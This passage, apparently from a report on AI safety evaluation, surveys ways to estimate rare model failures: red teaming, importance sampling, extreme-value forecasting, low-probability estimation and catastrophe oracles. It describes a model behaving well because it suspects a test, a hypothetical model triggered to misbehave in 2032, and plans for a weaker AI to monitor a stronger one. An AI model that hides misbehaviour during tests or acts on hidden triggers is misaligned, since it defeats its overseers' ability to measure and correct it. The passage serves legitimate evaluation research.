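Some of the clusters will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a tool divides 3,000 test cases into 100 clusters of 30, and the model's true error rate is 5% in all of them. There is about an 80% chance that at least one cluster will contain five or more errors, which is an observed error rate of about 17% or more. The developer therefore needs fresh examples to confirm a pattern, and these may be hard to find for a rare group.

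As with the clustering methods used in training, very small groups may not form a cluster, and a group with no test cases can't appear in any cluster.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately, a practice called red teaming. They write difficult inputs or use a program to generate them, and can find some failures much faster than random testing would.

The results of a search for failures are hard to turn into a failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that users may search harder than the testers did, and that a capable model might behave well because it suspects a test. Developers often train the model on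 the failures that testers find, but training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others, according to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024).

### Estimating the risk of a given prompt

Because a language model's answers vary, a single answer to each prompt is a weak test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

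An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or safe, and with so many answers its mistakes could add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged an answer to only 17.9% of the requests, so its error rate can't have been that high for every model.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. The researchers needed fewer because they used importance sampling, which draws answers from a model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference:

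1. Create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with harmful answers.
2. Draw answers from the unsafe version, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers drawn.

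For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time, and the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer 20% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of about 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%. If the researchers drew 500 answers from the original model, they would probably see no harmful ones.

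These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The researchers had only 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt for comparison, so they could not check estimates of much smaller probabilities this way.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. The researchers had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when someone else asks the same question in different words.

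The method requires access to the model's parameters and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. A direction based on known harms might not make an unforeseen harm any more common, so the estimate could be much too low.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues used a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among many more. Their method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution:

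1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rarity. The highest of 1,000 scores has a rarity of about one in 1,000, and the second highest about one in 500.
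5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to one of them.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. If the extrapolation follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, even though the highest p in the test was only about 1%.

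The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because they could calculate it without sampling answers from the model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 34% were too low.

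They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure together have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They also did not test what happens when the kinds of prompt change.

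*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) then tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested.

They trace the errors to three causes. Luck affects which prompts end up in the test, the highest scores may follow a curve instead of a line, and a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test altogether. The third cause matters most for unforeseen cases. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts contained on average 0.14 of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts contained about three. The line usually described only the milder prompts, so it was too low for the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting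 formula can fix this if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

They therefore trained the model to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. To stop the model from becoming riskier just to match the forecast, they used only adjustments that would lower a prompt's score. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest chance of a leak. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

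This could help a developer who needs repeated forecasts for familiar kinds of prompt. But the training requires a deployment-sized set of prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new sets of the same kinds they had trained on. They also proved that, with enough prompts, the worst case can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between testing and deployment, even if the two distributions are very close by standard measures.

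### Estimating a probability without an example

Importance sampling has to produce a failure before it can estimate how common the failure is. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an imaginary model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show the model made-up news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and keep behaving well.

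The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal structure. Suppose researchers find three internal signals that would cause a failure if all were active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the signals are independent, the probability of failure is 0.01³, or one in a million. The researchers can calculate this without finding an input that activates all three.

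Wu and Hilton tested this approach on language models with one, two or four layers. They gave the models random sequences of tokens and treated predicting one particular token next as the failure. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how likely each token was, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

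One method split the activations for each input into two parts, then combined each first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumed that the two parts were independent. The method did better than random sampling, but not as well as importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token.

That ranking depends on how researchers score the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search often failed for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know for a real failure.

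Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more common steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, creates variations of them, and repeats until some produce the token. If one in ten passes each of six steps, the estimate is one in a million. The method was less biased than recombining activations, which tended to overestimate the probability. But recombining did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. If the failure would be catastrophic, a developer may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

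All of these experiments used small models and single-token outputs, which a developer could simply block. The Alignment Research Center has since worked on theory, and Hilton describes its conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate something, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents such a method, which was much more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random parameters. Those networks are untrained, though, and the Center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate.

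Even a perfect estimate depends on the inputs that the testers consider. They need a way of generating articles that would occasionally produce a convincing one from 2032, though they don't need an actual example. Hilton suggests randomising details such as the president's name. If the failure is triggered only by something that the testers' articles could never contain, the estimate will miss it.

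### Recognising a catastrophe

In Paul Christiano's framework of learning with catastrophes, a catastrophe is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once. Developers don't have to list the situations that could cause one, but they need an oracle, which is a person or system that can judge from a record of what the model observed and did whether its behavior was catastrophic. They can consult the oracle during training, even about invented situations, but not while the model is in use.

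With unlimited computing power, the developer could search every possible situation, train the model on any catastrophe the oracle recognised, and repeat this until the search found none. This would cover cases missing from the original data. This method assumes that the model always has a safe option, and that the oracle ignores situations too implausible to expect the model to handle. In practice, there are far too many situations to search. An adversary can look for the most dangerous ones, but the model may still fail in a situation the adversary misses.

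The checks in this section replace the list of rare cases with different requirements:

| Check | Where the test cases come from | How people identify a failure | What else they must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Expected use | Labels or a judge | Enough tests |
| Worst group of a given size | Expected use | A measure of loss | Attributes, and a group size or acceptable loss |
| Error clustering | Expected use | Labels or a judge | Useful features and someone to interpret the clusters |
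| Search by testers | The testers' own ideas | A judge | A place to search |
| Risk of a given prompt | A chosen set of prompts | A judge | A model that fails in the same ways more often |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Expected use | A test for a chosen behaviour | The expected number of prompts |
| Low-probability estimation | A distribution that the testers define | A formal test of the output | Assumptions about the model's activations |
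| Learning with catastrophes | Every plausible situation | An oracle | A way to search those situations |

The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build a suitable detector of catastrophes. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine a stronger one's actions. The weaker system would have more time and could question the stronger one. The detector would not have to be very reliable, because a good method for estimating low probabilities could still reveal the risk of a kind of catastrophe it recognised only occasionally. But even a perfect estimate would be zero for a kind it never recognised. A detector trained on the same human comparisons as a reward model could miss the same cases.

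An oracle also needs the right records. During the San Francisco power cut, an oracle that checked each Waymo car's record separately could reasonably have approved every one. To recognise the backlog, it would have had to examine the records of many cars together, and someone would have had to think of that beforehand.
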